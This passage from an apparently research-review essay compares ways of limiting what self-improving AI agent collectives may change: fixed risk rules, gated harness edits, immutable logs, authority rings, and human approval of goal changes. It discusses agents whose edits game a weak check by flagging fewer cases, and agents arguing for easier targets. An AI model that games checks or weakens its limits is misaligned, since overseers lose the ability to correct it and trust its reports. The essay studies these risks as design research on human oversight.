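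The second proposal was an instruction for an agent to recommend action on opportunities that it had repeatedly missed, and the gate accepted it. In replays, the agent used the prescribed format in 5 of 20 relevant cases, up from none, but it named no more of the missed opportunities. The instruction relied on a count that the agent did not receive. Replay was therefore much better than the gate at detecting changes with little or no effect.

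Feng and colleagues also tested the core's rules on market data from 2015 to 2026. The rules reduced the portfolio's largest fall in value under all 50 random buying policies, and the median dropped from 37% to 28%. This is good evidence that the rules limit losses. But the researchers did not run a version whose agents could edit the rules, so the study doesn't show whether agents would have weakened or improved them.

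The fixed rules may also have lowered Steward's returns. Steward returned 5.0% during the live test, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.4%. Steward held fewer shares than its portfolio manager agent wanted, partly because the rules limited its purchases. An owner might accept lower returns for more safety, but Steward's agents had no way to propose a different balance.

### Changing only the harness

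*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a different boundary for agents that screen credit applicants. The agents may change the harness, which is the software around the model, but not the model itself. Bank supervisors expect to see what changed, why, how the bank tested it and who approved it. An edit to a prompt or program can come with that information, whereas retraining alters the whole model and leaves no list of separate changes to review.

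Akhtyamov tested a gate for such edits in a simulation where a regulator reinterprets a screening rule. Under the old rule, the system flags a suspicious owner who holds at least 25% of the first company in a chain. In one scenario, the regulator starts counting the owner's effective stake in the last company instead. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20%, so the system should no longer flag that person.

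The gate tests each edit on past cases. An edit must significantly reduce the kind of error that prompted it, and it may turn no more than 0.5% of the current version's correct decisions into errors. One edit was an instruction to ignore formal designations, such as an official listing. Among 4,561 harmless cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, which lowered the false alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points. But it would have turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, so the gate rejected it. The gate later accepted a switch to effective stakes, which turned only 0.31% of correct decisions into errors.

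The table compares this gate with two alternatives, each over 90 runs.

| How the system judged edits | Edits proposed | Edits accepted | Harmful edits accepted | Runs that ended up missing over 10% of the cases they should flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases, labeled by the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible errors in recent cases | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| Past cases, labeled by the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

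In the second row, the system accepted harmful edits because most of the damage went undetected. Reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so a system that flagged fewer people appeared to make fewer mistakes.

The third row shows how a fixed core can preserve a mistaken target. The gate rejected the exactly correct repair 470 times because the repair looked like an error under the old rule. It could accept the repair only after people wrote the new rule as code and used it to relabel the past cases. In this design, people revise the standard and the system finds a way to meet it. If they make a mistake in encoding the new rule, the system will follow the incorrect version.

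The 0.5% limit could also be wrong. In the hardest scenario, it blocked the correct repair in 5 of 10 runs. A 1% limit allowed the repair in all 10 and still blocked every harmful edit.

The simulation used no language models, and the correct repair was always among the available edits. It therefore tested how well a gate selects changes, not whether agents can invent them. The audit for harmful edits used cases very similar to those the gate used, so the zero for harmful edits in the first row is weaker evidence than the difference between the first and second rows.

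### Fixed records and constitutional rings

The fixed core can also consist of records and powers. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026), teams, topology and tools change with each task, while the records and the rules for writing to them persist. Each agent is an operator, a supervisor or a reviewer. Operators do the work. Supervisors inspect it and can halt a task, but they cannot choose what replaces it. Reviewers can approve changes, but only in cases that others bring to them.

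Under this framework, an incident can lead to a proposal for a new policy but cannot change the constitution directly. A log that no agent can edit also preserves the evidence that double-loop learning needs, but it does not determine who may act on that evidence. Zhu requires a second approval for major changes, which could come from a person, another reviewer or an automatic control. Designers who want people to control the goals would have to require that it come from a person. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, and makes no broad claim about performance.

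In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina divides authority into three rings:

| Ring | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable core | Mission, values and the agents' right to abstain from a task | People only |
| Standards | Metrics, governance and audits | The system proposes, and people approve |
| Protocols | Coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds | The system, after testing alternatives |

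People have more control over why the system acts, and the system has more control over how. For the support desk, helping customers would be part of the mission, handling time would be a metric, and the number of tickets each agent takes at once would be a protocol.

Simon's hierarchy of goals makes these lines harder to draw, because handling time is an end for the agents and a means for the company. A change in the outer ring can also affect the inner ones. If a threshold determines which complaints reach a manager, raising it could hide evidence that a metric is wrong. Dochkina's experiments did not test the rings, which remain a theoretical proposal.

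### People in the second loop

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* reserves the second loop for people, who may revise the specification when repairs keep failing. If the number of violated checks does not fall for three rounds in a row, the problem goes to a person, who may find that one of the checks is at fault. The model can draft and carry out a change to the project's rules, but only a person can approve it.

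The case for this restriction does not depend on the model trying to escape its rules. Models learn from many code bases and tend to drift toward common practice. If a model could also amend the local rules, those rules would drift the same way.

The design comes from one project, whose developers repeatedly rebuilt a program from 64 specifications. Written instructions alone did not stop the model from breaking the same rules, but automatic checks caught the violations. The fixed parts also decayed, so they need maintenance even if nobody wants to change them. Audits found checks that still enforced abandoned rules, and others that passed because they no longer covered all the files they were supposed to.

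The project offers less evidence about how well people revise goals. One person was the main rule-maker, the subject expert and the judge of whether the specifications met real needs, so the project did not test what happens when those roles conflict. It also had no regular review of whether the software served its users, although the design theory includes one.

### For and against a revisable core

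The main argument for a fixed core is that a search can try hundreds of edits, and any one of them could remove an important limit. If the limit is outside the search, good scores cannot justify removing it. The people who set the limit also remain responsible for it. But that responsibility means little if they never reconsider the limit. A target that was right at first can become wrong, as in Akhtyamov's simulation.

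A collective with a revisable core could correct such a target without waiting for anyone. It could also drop a limit that was right, especially one that guards against rare disasters. Suppose a limit costs an investor 1% of the portfolio each year and prevents a 30% loss that has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. The limit is worth keeping because it prevents an average loss of 1.5% a year, more than it costs. But there is a 77% chance that five years will pass without the disaster. A collective learning from that record would then see only the limit's costs and have good evidence for dropping it, which would be a mistake.

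A mistaken everyday target often produces evidence much sooner than a mistaken limit on rare and severe harm, as when customers reopen support tickets every month. This is a reason to protect such limits more strongly than everyday targets, especially if people can reverse a change to the target. None of these studies has tested protecting the two differently.

### Reporting without deciding

A middle course would let a collective argue that a governing variable is wrong but leave the decision to people. Parts of this already exist. Dochkina's second ring allows proposals about metrics, and Zhu's supervisors can send evidence to reviewers. In Steward, the agent that reviewed each quarter reported two anomalies to the operators instead of editing prompts to try to fix them. Those anomalies were in its data, so the case shows that an agent can report a problem to people, but not that it can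 recognize a bad goal.

Steward's proposal form provides no way to name the core, which prevents people from using it to edit the core but also from using it to object to the core. A designer could keep this form and add a separate one for objections, which would not change anything by themselves. The support desk's agents could then send their manager the 180 reopened tickets, with examples where answering quickly and solving the problem lastingly required different choices. The manager could judge those cases and decide whether to keep the 10-minute target.

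The middle course resembles Model II in that both sides can present evidence and challenge each other's reasoning. But under Model II people also share control over decisions, while the middle course reserves the final choice for one side. To keep the exchange from becoming a formality, the people in charge would have to explain why they were keeping a target and what evidence would change their minds. If they ignored objections, they would be exercising the unilateral control that Argyris and Schön describe in Model I.

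Agents might also argue for targets that are easier to meet, and busy managers might approve their proposals without much thought. It would help if each objection included cases a person could check independently. Designers should avoid rewarding agents for getting proposals accepted, since that would favor persuasive arguments over accurate ones. For urgent problems, agents could have the power to stop a task without choosing what happens next, as Zhu proposes for supervisors.

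None of these studies compared a collective that could object to its goals with one that could not. Researchers could do this by giving both collectives one mistaken target and one burdensome but necessary limit. They could then measure how often the people in charge corrected the target and how often they kept the limit.
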